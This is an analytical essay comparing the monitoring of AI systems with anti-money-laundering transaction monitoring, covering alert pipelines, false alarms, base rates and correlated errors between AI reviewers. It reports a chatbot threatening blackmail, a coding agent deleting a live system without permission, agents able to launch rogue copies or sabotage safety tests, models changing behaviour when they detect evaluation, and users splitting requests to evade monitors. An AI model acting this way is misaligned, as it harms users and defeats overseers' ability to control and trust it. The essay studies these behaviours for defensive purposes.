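# Defensive AI against rogue AI: lessons from anti-money-laundering monitoring

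## What would a defensive AI do, and why compare it with bank monitoring?

Defensive AI is AI designed to detect, block or stop harmful activity by other AI systems or the people using them. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, argued that the United States should make it a third part of its AI policy, alongside export controls on chips and the safeguards that AI companies build into their models. Nouri describes a system trained on records of ordinary activity and known attacks, which flags unusual activity and acts to contain it, possibly before anyone notices a problem.

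Nouri counts the software that catches fraudulent bank payments as an early version of defensive AI. Anti-money-laundering (AML) monitoring, the legally required screening of customers and transactions for signs of criminal money, is closer to the task of defending against rogue AI. Fraud usually has a victim who complains, so the bank learns whether its software was right. Everyone involved in a launderer's transfer wants it to go through, so nobody complains. People who watch AI systems for hidden bad behaviour mostly lack that feedback too.

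*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares AML monitoring with the reporting of drug side effects and of aviation incidents as possible precedents for monitoring the everyday use of AI models. None matches exactly, but Ansari judges AML the closest in structure because private companies do the monitoring, transaction by transaction. Ansari draws three lessons about design: identity checks are feasible on a very large scale, authorities have to keep adjusting the thresholds for reports, and evasion stays limited only where countries coordinate. How much crime AML monitoring stops is a separate question, and a more useful one for judging what to expect from defensive AI.

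### Misaligned, misused and rogue AI

A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an early version of a leading chatbot that made repeated threats to a user, including threats of blackmail and hacking, which neither the company nor the user wanted.

A misused AI does what its user asks, and the user intends harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of a hacker who gets an AI system's help in attacking critical infrastructure. The paper treats mistakes separately, such as when an AI running a power grid burns out a line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. Whether the damage was a mistake depends on what the AI knew, so a monitor that sees only the burnt-out line cannot tell.

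A rogue AI acts harmfully outside the control of any responsible person or organisation. RAND, an American research institute, used a fictional case in a crisis exercise. Players advising the US president learned that uncontrolled AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps) had launched a cyberattack and were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure for no known motive.

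Much of the literature treats "rogue" and "misaligned" as the same thing. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) collects definitions of "loss of control" that range from AI operating outside human control to AI actively undermining it, and adds that people can lose control in ways that have little to do with misalignment. For example, a criminal might release an agent that does exactly what its maker wanted, then lose the means to recall it, which would make the agent rogue but not misaligned. The threatening chatbot was misaligned, but it wasn't rogue because its developer could still switch it off.

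As of June 2026, nobody had confirmed a real case of an AI system operating outside human control, according to *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026). But the possibility no longer looks remote. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (November 2026) quotes an assessment that the agents AI companies use internally plausibly have "the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments", meaning copies that run without the company's permission.

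### Three different jobs

Proposals for defensive AI cover at least three jobs, and evidence about one does not carry over to the others automatically.

The most familiar form of defensive AI screens requests and answers on a company's own platform. Everything a user types passes through the company's servers, so the company can check it. Shah and colleagues list what a detector could use: the request, the model's draft answer, the earlier conversation, the user's history, other users' histories, and background information about the user. The detectors that are cheapest to run are probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity. Language models trained or instructed to spot misuse cost more and respond more slowly. Human reviewers are slower still, though perhaps harder to trick. A company can combine these methods, for example by running a small model over all traffic and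 sending the uncertain cases to a larger one. When a detector flags something, the company can end the conversation, insert an instruction encouraging the model to refuse, or quietly move the user to a weaker model.

Watching AI agents as they work is a different task, because they can cause harm even when no user intends it. Bollinger and colleagues describe a December 2025 incident in which a coding agent at Amazon Web Services was given a routine bug to fix, decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the live system, and caused a 13-hour outage. A monitor has to compare each action with the assigned task and step in before the command runs. Shah and colleagues borrow an approach from computer security, which is to treat the AI as an untrusted insider, restrict what it can access, and monitor what it does. The stakes are higher when agents do AI research, because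 a misaligned agent could sabotage the tests meant to reveal misalignment in its successor, as *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* warns.

The remaining job is to pursue a system already loose on networks, where no company holds the full logs. Bollinger and colleagues propose looking instead for outward traces, such as unexpected copies on cloud servers, traffic to the few companies that serve the most capable models, and odd patterns in bills and purchases of computing power. These traces would help to find a rogue system, but stopping it is harder. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, examines extreme options that include a specialised "hunter/killer" AI to go after the rogue system.

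### One customer, from new account to seizure

Take an invented customer, Dennis Pruitt, who opens an account for his tile shop at an American bank. Most of the rules that follow appear in FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, part of the handbook for US bank examiners. (The FFIEC is the council through which the federal bank regulators coordinate.)

The bank first has to form a reasonable belief that it knows who Pruitt is. It looks at a government identity document and compares his name with lists of known or suspected terrorists. For a customer with ties to a high-risk country, it would also check who else owns the business or search old news stories for the customer's name. It also records what activity to expect from the account, including Pruitt's estimate that he takes in about $4,000 a week in cash.

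From then on, software screens his transactions. Simpler systems apply fixed rules, while adaptive ones compare an account with its past activity and with similar customers' accounts. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so launderers split large sums into smaller deposits, which is itself a crime when done to avoid the report. A common rule is therefore to flag cash amounts just below the threshold, for instance between $7,000 and $10,000. In March, Pruitt deposits $9,500, $9,200 and $9,700 in cash within eight days, and the system creates an alert, a case marked for further review.

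An alert means only that the software has matched an account's behaviour to a pattern in past data. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (2026) points out that those patterns may be shifting or only partly understood. So an analyst opens the case, reads the account records and looks Pruitt up online. The FFIEC handbook lists a property sale, an inheritance and a gift as legitimate events that can raise a flag. If the analyst found one of these, the bank would close the alert and Pruitt would never know about it. The analyst finds no such explanation, so the file goes to a person or committee with the authority to decide whether to report him. The handbook calls that decision "an inherently subjective judgment".

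The bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR), the confidential report that a financial institution must send to the authorities when it suspects crime. It must report possible laundering that totals $5,000 or more, even if it only has reason to suspect it. The bank has 30 days to file, starting when it concludes that the activity is suspicious rather than when the alert appears. Nobody at the bank may tell Pruitt about the report. He also has little prospect of suing over it, because federal law protects the bank from civil liability. The bank may well keep his account open, sometimes at the request of the police.

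The report goes to FinCEN, the US financial intelligence unit, which receives such reports and passes them to investigators. *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (2026) puts the number of such reports in fiscal year 2024 at 4.7 million. The bank does not have to establish that a crime took place, because investigation is now up to law enforcement. If an investigator picks up the report, she can demand records, trace the cash to the drug dealer who pays Pruitt for his help, and take the case to a prosecutor. A court can then order the money seized.

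### The matching steps for AI

The table sets the nearest AI step beside each of these, for platform screening and for the monitoring of agents.

| Step at a bank | Screening users on a platform | Watching an AI agent at work |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Login and payment details; fuller vetting for access to risky capabilities | No counterpart: no document proves what a model's aims are |
| Transaction screening | Classifiers score requests and answers | A second AI reads the agent's commands and, where visible, its written reasoning |
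| Alert | A score above a set threshold | A score above a set threshold |
| Analyst review | A larger model, then a person | A larger model, then one of the developer's employees |
| SAR | Voluntary referral to the police | No general counterpart |
| Financial intelligence unit | No general counterpart | No general counterpart |
| Investigation | Police, if there is a human suspect | The developer examines its own model |
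| Seizure | No counterpart; the nearest thing is closing the account | No counterpart; the nearest thing is shutting the model down or retraining it |

The table has no column for pursuing a loose system, because pursuit starts where the table ends. It involves no customer or account, and it resembles an investigator's work more than a bank's. The AI agents being monitored are also more like the bank's own staff than like Pruitt. US rules treat insiders more strictly than customers, requiring a bank to report criminal abuse by an insider whatever the amount.

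Platform screening closely resembles bank monitoring up to the point of analyst review, but less so after that. AI companies sometimes report users. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude, the company's chatbot, about violent ideas. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, a commentator's article, counts two such referrals in six weeks, both voluntary and neither made under a published threshold. Pruitt's bank, by contrast, had a legal duty to report, with a dollar threshold and a deadline.

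AI companies also have no general equivalent of FinCEN to pool their suspicions. Some governments now ask for reports of serious AI incidents, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no instrument with a binding duty to report near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. In Israel, some misuse of AI already reaches the state through financial reports, because the AML authority instructs reporting bodies to file when suspicion arises through the use of generative AI or deepfakes. A wider channel would face legal problems that banks mostly do not have, because monitoring people's queries is, according to Ansari, closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting.

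The comparison is weakest for seizure. A court can take back laundered money, but a provider that closes an account cannot take back the answers it has already given. It can, however, withhold an answer before the user sees it, which is faster than anything in the SAR process. Neither closing accounts nor withholding answers helps with open-weight models, whose parameters are public, so anyone can run them without the developer's monitoring. Cash and informal transfer networks similarly let launderers avoid bank monitoring, but launderers usually want their money back in the banking system eventually, where software can check it again, while users of an open-weight model never have to return to a monitored service.

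### What counts as a false alarm

Four measures help describe how well any of these detectors works. For example, say a small bank has 100 accounts, of which 20 launder money, and its software flags 16 of the launderers along with 8 of the 80 honest customers. The base rate is the share of all monitored cases that are harmful, here 20 per cent. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, here 16 of 20, or 80 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 8 of 80, or 10 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful, here 16 of 24, or about 67 per cent. Real base rates are much lower than in this example; *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026) describes potential laundering as only a small fraction of all transactions.

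People who work on AML often use these terms differently. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Money Laundering Risks in the Banking System* (2023) gives a "false positive rate" for alerts, meaning the share that turn out to be false. In the small bank, that would be 8 of 24, or 33 per cent, while the statistical definition gives 10 per cent. A reader who compares a bank's false positive rate with an AI developer's could easily be comparing two different quantities.

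"False positive" on its own also has two meanings. It can be an alert that the bank closes, as it would have closed Pruitt's if he had inherited the money, or a SAR that the bank files and no investigator ever uses. Neither shows that the customer is innocent. An analyst may believe a launderer's story, and police with more urgent cases may leave an accurate report unread. The AI versions have the same weakness, because a reviewer who dismisses an alert about an agent is giving an opinion, and the agent may still have misbehaved.

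### Four points of comparison

Banks' experience with monitoring is relevant to defensive AI in four ways: volume, accuracy, evasion and incentives. Volume matters because software produces alerts faster than people can read them, whether at a bank or an AI company. Accuracy matters because both kinds of monitor look for something rare in a mass of ordinary activity, and unusual activity is not necessarily criminal. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Money Laundering Risks in the Banking System* observes that anti-money-laundering systems detect unusual patterns rather than crime itself.

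Evading AI monitoring can closely resemble evading bank monitoring. Pruitt split his cash into deposits that each looked harmless, and Shah and colleagues describe users who similarly break a dangerous request into harmless-looking questions. A misaligned AI may also work out when someone is testing it, a problem banks do not face. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that models increasingly recognise evaluations and change their behaviour in response.

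Banks and AI companies have different incentives. A bank that misses a launderer risks a fine, while much of the harm from a needless report falls on an innocent customer. That can push a bank towards defensive reporting, which means reporting weakly suspicious cases to avoid being punished for missing one. It can also lead to de-risking, where a bank closes or refuses whole groups of accounts because checking them costs more than they earn. An AI company wants to keep its paying users, and no regulator requires it to report most of what its monitors find, so until the law changes it may err towards acting on too few cases.

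## How many bank alerts lead to anything?

Very few of the alerts that bank staff review lead to any follow-up by law enforcement. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 large American banks by their trade body, the Bank Policy Institute, reports that the banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed just over 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs). Some of the banks also tracked what happened to their SARs, and at those banks law enforcement followed up on a median of 4 per cent.

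| Stage | Total for 2017 | Per 1,000 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts reviewed | about 16 million | 1,000 |
| SARs filed | about 640,000 | 40 |
| SARs that law enforcement followed up | about 25,600 | 1.6 |

The last row assumes that the 4 per cent median held across all 19 banks. If it did, staff worked through about 625 alerts for each SAR that an investigator asked about. A low yield is partly unavoidable, since even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when its target is rare.

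The estimate is rough. The Bank Policy Institute represents companies that pay for the monitoring, and it ran the survey to support changes to a regime it calls "outdated and misaligned". The follow-up rate is a median, so the true total would be higher if the largest banks had a higher rate. Alerts and SARs also don't match one to one, because one SAR can draw on several alerts, and some SARs begin with a cashier's suspicion instead of an alert.

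Follow-up is also an imperfect measure of success. An investigator may contact the bank and then drop the case without a conviction. But investigators can also read a SAR in FinCEN's database without telling the bank, and the survey doesn't count those readings. The bank that reported Dennis Pruitt, the invented tile-shop owner, might never learn that a detective had used its report to find his home address.

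Splitting cash deposits, as Pruitt did, is a common reason for alerts. It accounted for 18 per cent of alerts at banks that sorted them by type, and investigators followed up on 3,545 of the SARs about it. If the 18 per cent applied to all 16 million alerts, that would be about 1.2 follow-ups per thousand of these alerts, though the true yield is probably higher because not every bank kept these records. Identifying risky customers in advance didn't narrow the search much. The banks classed about 2.36 million customers as high-risk, but only about 6 per cent of them were the subject of a SAR that year, and 0.3 per cent the subject of a follow-up.

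Banks have had little help finding out which of their reports were useful. In March 2025, IRS Criminal Investigation, part of the US tax agency, announced a programme to tell them, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. That was 55 years after Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act, the law behind most US reporting. An AI developer that monitors its own agents is better placed, because its employees investigate the alerts themselves. They can record how each one ended and adjust the monitor accordingly.

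### What investigators do with the reports

FinCEN sees more of what happens after filing than the banks do, because investigators search the reports in its database. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* reports that financial institutions filed 4.8 million SARs that year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, and 21.5 million reports of cash transactions above $10,000. People at 464 agencies have access to FinCEN's own search tool and ran 2.5 million searches with it. Federal agencies that have built the data into their own systems ran another 61.4 million, for a total of 63.9 million.

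A search is weak evidence that a report helped anyone. IRS investigators ran 3.9 million searches in a year when they opened 2,792 investigations, or about 1,400 searches for each new case. Some searches concerned older cases, but most must have turned up nothing that changed an investigation.

About half of the 2,792 investigations concerned tax crime, and the rest concerned other offences such as laundering drug money. The IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026) traces 11.7 per cent of the year's investigations to a report filed under the Bank Secrecy Act. At least one such report was on file about the main subject in 88.6 per cent of investigations.

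FinCEN also reports that the FBI arrested 5,957 people connected to such reports during the year. It counts 4,727 indictments and 2,795 convictions of people connected to them. The reports overlapped with 47.6 per cent of the FBI's active investigations into organised drug crime, but only 15.1 per cent of those into international terrorism.

### Cato's case for failure and FinCEN's case for value

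In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, Anthony (2026) takes these numbers as proof that the system doesn't work. Anthony writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that wants Congress to end the Bank Secrecy Act. The 28.7 million is the number of reports of all kinds in fiscal 2025, and the 275 is Anthony's estimate of how many investigations they started.

The estimate contains two mistakes. Anthony had no total for 2025, so he used the average of earlier years, 2,631 investigations, but the agency's annual report gives 2,792. The 11.7 per cent is the share of investigations that began with any kind of report. Within that share, SARs started 89.3 per cent of the cases and cash reports started the 9.2 per cent that FinCEN gives. Anthony also treats the 11.7 per cent as covering SARs alone, and the 9.2 per cent as a separate share of all investigations. His 275 matches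 2,631 × 11.7% × 89.3%, so it leaves out the cases that cash reports started. With the right total, about 327 investigations began with a report, about 292 of them with a SAR.

That correction adds about a fifth to Anthony's number, which makes little difference. A bigger problem is that he compares every report in the country with the new cases of one agency, which has roughly 2,000 special agents. Anthony also tries a more generous test, crediting the reports with all 5,957 FBI arrests, and gets a success rate of 0.02 per cent. But this still counts only one agency's arrests, and three quarters of the 28.7 million reports are cash reports, which banks file because of the size of the sum, whether or not anyone suspects a crime. Several reports can also concern the same person. In the FBI's complex financial crime programme, 5,257 subjects appeared in 14,167 SARs, so even if every subject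 had been arrested, Anthony's method would have given a success rate of only 37 per cent.

FinCEN's evidence also has gaps. The 88.6 per cent may include cases in which the report about the suspect played no part. Two thirds of the IRS investigations had a main subject with at least one cash report, but anyone who runs a busy restaurant is likely to have some. To show that the reports single out criminals, FinCEN would need to say how often similar people who are not under investigation have reports on file, which it does not do.

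FinCEN also cites a 98 per cent conviction rate, averaged over three years, for IRS cases with reports on file. The IRS gives a rate of 89 per cent for all its cases in 2025. If both rates were measured in the same way over the same period, defendants without any report would have been convicted only about a fifth of the time, which is implausible. The two rates were probably calculated differently, so the gap between them can't be used to judge the reports' value.

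Its survey of users has a similar weakness. About 1,400 people who search the database answered, and around nine in ten said the reports helped them identify new leads or support existing investigations. FinCEN concedes in a footnote that the low response rate may limit how useful the results are. Anthony adds that investigators would naturally value free information.

### Starting a case and helping one

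The survey and the IRS figures can both be true, although Anthony thinks they contradict each other. In the survey, 86 per cent of users said the data helped to open a new investigation or examination, while fewer than 12 per cent of IRS cases began with a report. An investigator can answer yes after one useful report in a year, even if most of her cases began elsewhere.

Suppose nobody suspects Pruitt until his bank reports him, and a detective who reads the SAR opens a case. The report has started an investigation that might never have happened otherwise. Now suppose the police arrest his drug dealer first, search the database for the dealer's associates and find Pruitt's deposits. The same report has helped with an existing case. It may have saved the police weeks of work and led them to the money, but they already knew about the crime.

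The best survey evidence points mostly to a mixture of the two. For *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed 5,257 investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies. More than 72 per cent had used the reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018, and they most often found them relevant for identifying new subjects or expanding cases already under way. This is stronger evidence than FinCEN's survey because GAO designed its sample to represent the agencies' staff, but it still relies on investigators' own judgement of what helped.

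Some of the help is modest. Anthony recounts a conversation with William Fox, a former director of FinCEN. Fox was delighted to learn that the FBI used his agency's data, but then heard that the data was a good source for a suspect's verified name and address. Anthony concludes that if reports matter mainly after the police have noticed a crime, the police could get a warrant and request the records then.

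That would work less well when investigators don't know which bank to ask. FinCEN already offers a partial solution by letting investigators with credible evidence of terrorism or money laundering ask institutions across the country whether they hold a suspect's account. In fiscal 2025 it handled 1,065 such requests about 6,883 people and received 64,259 positive responses. So searches on request could provide some of the help that SARs do. But investigators can only make a request once somebody suspects the customer, and a request made years later would not recover an analyst's explanation of why the deposits looked wrong at the time.

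The same limit matters for AI agents. When the coding agent at Amazon Web Services caused a 13-hour outage, nobody needed an alert to notice. Stored logs would have been enough to work out what had happened, much as old SARs help detectives who already have a suspect. But if an agent quietly sabotages a safety test, there may be no visible event to prompt an investigation, so the investigation would have to start with an alert from the monitor. At the IRS, only about one investigation in nine began with a SAR.

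### Cash reports that nobody opens

Anti-money-laundering monitoring collects cash reports by a fixed rule and leaves the sorting until later. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) calculates that adjusting it would have raised the threshold to about $72,880 in 2023 and cut the number of reports by at least 90 per cent in every year since 2014.

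Financial institutions filed about 167 million cash reports from 2014 to 2023, and law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4 per cent of them through FinCEN's portal during that period. GAO found that in 2023 alone, agencies opened less than 3 per cent of the decade's reports through the portal and their internal systems combined. GAO recommended that FinCEN reduce the number of unused reports, perhaps by raising the reporting threshold. FinCEN agreed, but was still studying the change in September 2025.

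A report that goes unread for years may still prove useful, because nobody knows in advance which customer will become a suspect. The IRS makes a similar argument against raising the reporting threshold. Of the investigations in fiscal 2025 that rested solely on a cash report, 67 per cent had a main subject with at least one report below $20,000 that combined several transactions from the same day.

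The number of cases is small, though. Cash reports started about 30 IRS investigations in fiscal 2025, or one for roughly every 700,000 filed that year. SARs started one for roughly every 16,000. Some of those cases may have begun with reports from earlier years, and other agencies use the reports too, but these facts don't easily explain a gap of more than fortyfold. The most likely reason is that a person has already looked at a SAR and decided that something is wrong. This is a reason for an AI company to review alerts before passing them on, even though review takes time, because a recipient who gets every alert above a threshold will leave most of them unread.

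### How much money the authorities recover

European figures for the later stages are similar. In 2017 Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated that about 10 per cent of suspicious transaction reports in the EU led to further investigation and that the authorities confiscated only about 1 per cent of criminal proceeds.

Europol returned to the question in 2023, this time counting money that police had seized, which courts may later release. It found that nine criminal markets in the EU earned between €92 billion and €188 billion a year and that seizures came to between 2.2 and 4.4 per cent of that, as Paulic reports in *EU law enforcement agencies still only succeed in recovering a tiny proportion*. Europol considered even the higher earnings estimate too low and judged the real share to be below 2 per cent. Seizures had still grown, from about €2.4 billion a year in the early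 2010s to €4.1 billion a year in 2020 and 2021, according to *Money laundering criminals are adapting to new technology faster than authorities*, an article by ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists.

The bleakest estimate is a global one from Pol (2020), who argues in *Anti-money laundering* that the policy affects less than 0.1 per cent of criminal finances. Pol compares the roughly $3 billion recovered each year with an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds, a calculation quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021). Pol estimates that compliance costs more than $300 billion, a hundred times the amount recovered.

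Both estimates suggest that criminals keep nearly all of their money, though Europol's 2 per cent ceiling is twenty times Pol's figure. The estimates cover different places and count recoveries differently, and both divide by an amount of criminal money that nobody has measured. Pol warns that the data are "poorly validated" and that the findings cannot be definitive. The recovery rate also doesn't measure how well banks spot and report suspicious activity, because police seize some cash in raids that no bank report prompted, and some good SARs go unread.

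### Does monitoring reduce crime?

*AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023), a post on the Moneyness blog, responds to critics like Pol by arguing that a system could recover almost nothing and still be worth having if it made crime less attractive. It relies on a study of six Dutch operations that carried drug money to Colombia between 2003 and 2011. Police had arrested the coordinators and seized their financial records, which ranged from scribbled notes to detailed spreadsheets.

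A typical shipment was €300,000 in a courier's suitcase. The coordinator paid about 3 per cent to exchange small notes for €500 notes, 2 to 3 per cent to the courier and 0.5 per cent for flights. Including intercepted couriers, management and the broker's profit, the full cost was 10 to 15 per cent, or €30,000 to €45,000 a trip. Moneyness puts a bank transfer at around 0.5 per cent, which would be €1,500. The extra cost works like a tax on drug trafficking, even when police seize none of the cash.

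This is a good reason not to judge monitoring by seizures alone. Screening against sanctions lists raises the same problem. The 19 banks in the American survey reported a median true-match rate of 0.00004 per cent, and some had no true customer matches. The rate could be this low whether the screening is wasted effort or people on the lists avoid opening accounts in their own names because they expect to be caught.

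But six operations that the police caught cannot show how most drug money travels. A reader pointed out below the post that the study calls its explanation for such an expensive method "highly speculative and incomplete". Other traffickers may have used banks successfully. Harvey and Sittlington, who studied deterrence and the recovery of criminal assets, found that criminals had used their knowledge to get around the system.

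Another reader was only partly right to object that the criminal world as a whole loses nothing because the fees go to other criminals. The airline keeps the fare, and couriers spend time they could have used for something else. A fee that goes to another criminal still leaves the trafficker with less money, which may deter someone for whom the trade was barely worth the risk. We cannot tell from the Dutch accounts how many people are in that position.

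The deterrent effect also depends on how much criminals need clean money. Haak (2025), in *To Launder or Not to Launder*, models the criminal's decision mathematically and gives dirty income a value of its own, since it can be spent or invested directly. Suppose a dealer has €100 in dirty cash that is worth €80 to him unlaundered, because he can't use it to buy a house or put it in a pension. If laundering costs €10, he launders the cash and ends up with €90. If stricter monitoring raises the cost to €20, he has €80 either way. Raising it to €50 takes nothing more from him, because he spends the cash dirty. In this example, monitoring can cut the dealer's return by at most €20 per €100, however good it gets. A corrupt official who wants to buy property in London would lose far more, because dirty cash is worth less to him.

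Figures on AI misuse could have a similar gap. A count of banned accounts leaves out the would-be hacker who never tried, and the one who switched to a weaker open-weight model and took three weeks longer to write the same attack. Those delays would be a benefit, but no company could see them in its own logs.

The useful question is whether monitoring reduces crime, and hardly anyone has tested this properly. Testing it is hard partly because officials disagree about what the policy is for. In *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy*, Ferwerda (2018) reports that policymakers and prosecutors across the EU gave aims ranging from fighting drug crime to confiscating assets. Some said the aim was to comply with the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the international standards, but a country can comply fully without preventing any crime.

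International evaluators have rated countries on "effectiveness" since 2014, but Pol argues that these ratings mostly relabel activities as outcomes. He draws on Levi, Reuter and Halliday, who wrote in 2018 that the evaluations bear little resemblance to what social scientists mean by effectiveness, which is "how well an intervention does in achieving its goals". The data for a better test are also often missing. In another review, GAO found that the United States needed a consistent way to track the outcomes of its work against illicit finance.

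Even with better records, researchers would have little to compare. Nearly every country has adopted some version of the FATF standards, so there are few places left to observe similar criminals and banks without those standards. In AI, companies still differ widely in what they monitor and when they step in, and a researcher with access to several of them could compare how much harm each fails to stop. That comparison will become harder if regulators require every company to use the same system before anyone has measured whether it works.

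## Why does an accurate detector still raise mostly false alarms?

Banks dismiss most of their alerts, which can happen even when their software is good. When nearly all customers are honest, wrongly flagging a small fraction of them can produce more alerts than all the launderers do. We can calculate how many more with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

Precision is the correct flags divided by all the flags, which was 16/24 at the small bank with 100 accounts. As a share of all cases, the correct flags are the base rate times recall, and the wrong flags are the harmless share times the false positive rate. So:

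precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ [(base rate × recall) + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate]

Suppose an AI company screens 100 million conversations, of which one in a million is harmful. Its detector has 95 per cent recall and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. (These numbers are illustrative.) The detector flags 95 of the 100 harmful conversations. It also flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones, which is about 100,000. Precision is therefore about 0.095 per cent, or one real case in every 1,050 alerts.

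Better recall would hardly help, because catching every harmful case would add only five true alerts. For half the alerts to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall from about one in a thousand to about one in a million. The same detector would work well if harm were more common.

| Base rate | True alerts per 100 million | False alerts per 100 million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 950,000 | 99,000 | 91% |
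| 1 in 1,000 | 95,000 | 99,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,500 | about 100,000 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 95 | about 100,000 | 0.095% |

A company that tested this detector on a set in which half the conversations were harmful would measure a precision of 99.9 per cent. Overall accuracy, the share of all cases that a detector gets right, is just as misleading. A detector that never flagged anything would classify 99.9999 per cent of the conversations in the example correctly. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) built a keyword filter for toxic comments that was nearly 95 per cent accurate but found only 33 per cent of the toxic ones. The Act, an EU law, requires social media platforms to publish indicators of their filters' "accuracy" but doesn't define the word, so a platform could comply by reporting overall accuracy.

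### Axelsson's argument about computer break-ins

Computer security faced this problem long before anyone monitored chatbots. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small network that logged 100,000 events a day, two of them break-ins. With a false positive rate of one in 1,000, its security officer would get about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. Even if the detector caught every break-in, it would need a false positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At that same rate, but with a more realistic recall of 70 per cent, 58 per cent of the alarms would be real.

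Axelsson doubted that even this would be good enough. Studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm long before half of its warnings are false, though nobody had run the same experiments on security staff. Several of the detectors he reviewed had false positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high, while a few that looked for known attack signatures came close to his target. Two decades later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) returned to the argument and found that the field still lacked a clear understanding of how low the false alarm rate has to be.

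### Adding a second reviewer

The usual remedy is to check each alert again. Suppose the AI company passes its 100,000 alerts to a second, more thorough model with 90 per cent recall and a false positive rate of 1 per cent. The second model keeps about 86 of the 95 true alerts and about 1,000 of the false ones, which raises precision, the share of alerts that are real, from 0.095 per cent to about 8 per cent. However, the company now misses 14 harmful conversations instead of five, because the second model discards some true alerts and cannot recover conversations the first model missed.

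The improvement is easier to follow in odds. If the two reviewers' errors are independent, each reviewer multiplies the odds that a flagged case is harmful by its recall divided by its false positive rate. The first multiplies the odds by 950 and the second by 90, so odds of one to a million become about 0.0855 to one, which is the same 8 per cent probability.

In 2020 FinCEN estimated that banks spend about 20 minutes per case, according to the law firm Sidley (2020). At that speed, the first detector's alerts would take about 33,000 hours to read, or 350 hours for each harmful conversation found. If the 100 million conversations were one day's traffic, the company would need about 4,200 reviewers working eight-hour days, or 45 after the second check. FinCEN allowed another 25 minutes to document each decision not to file a report, which would more than double the work if AI companies had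 to do the same.

### When both reviewers make the same mistakes

Suppose the first detector's false alarms come mostly from novelists asking how a character might poison somebody, and the same requests fool the second reviewer. With a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the second reviewer would wrongly flag a million of the 100 million conversations if it read them all. The 100,000 that fooled the first detector could all be among that million. The second reviewer would then flag them all again, leaving the company with at most 90 true alerts among about 100,000. The company would have gained almost nothing by paying for the second reviewer, even though its false positive rate was exactly as advertised.

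AI models share many of their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers and compared their errors with trusted labels. Three leading models from different companies were each right more than 90 per cent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The researchers also made ten judges by using two styles of prompt with each of five weaker open-weight models. These judges' errors had an average correlation of only 0.21, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means identical errors, but the ten together provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

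Even with a correlation of 0.21, the second reviewer in the example would repeat about 67 per cent of the first one's false alarms, leaving 67,000 of them instead of 1,000. Pairing a leading model with a weaker one would reduce that to about 23,000, since Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the two groups. These models were making frequent errors on a different task, though, so the correlation could be lower or higher for rare false alarms.

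Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested a setup closer to staged review. They had cheap classifiers grade essays, chatbot replies and other texts, and pass the uncertain cases to language models. On the classifiers' most confident errors, more than 85 per cent of the language models' verdicts repeated the mistake, compared with about half if the errors had been independent. The combinations saved money, but the best one was only 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the strongest single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. Confident errors matter most for monitoring, because an alert is by design a case that the first detector scored highly.

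A second reviewer from another company may still make the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer, but Hossain and colleagues found about as many between models from different companies as between models from the same one. Both studies found that accurate models can share many errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

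Agreement between the reviewers isn't reassuring either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that models sharing an internally consistent error never contradict each other, so comparing their answers can't expose it. A company can at least measure shared false alarms with little effort. It has plenty of false alarms, so people could label a few hundred and count how many the second reviewer repeats. Shared misses are much harder to count because nobody has a set of missed cases to label.

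### How likely must harm be before a case is worth flagging?

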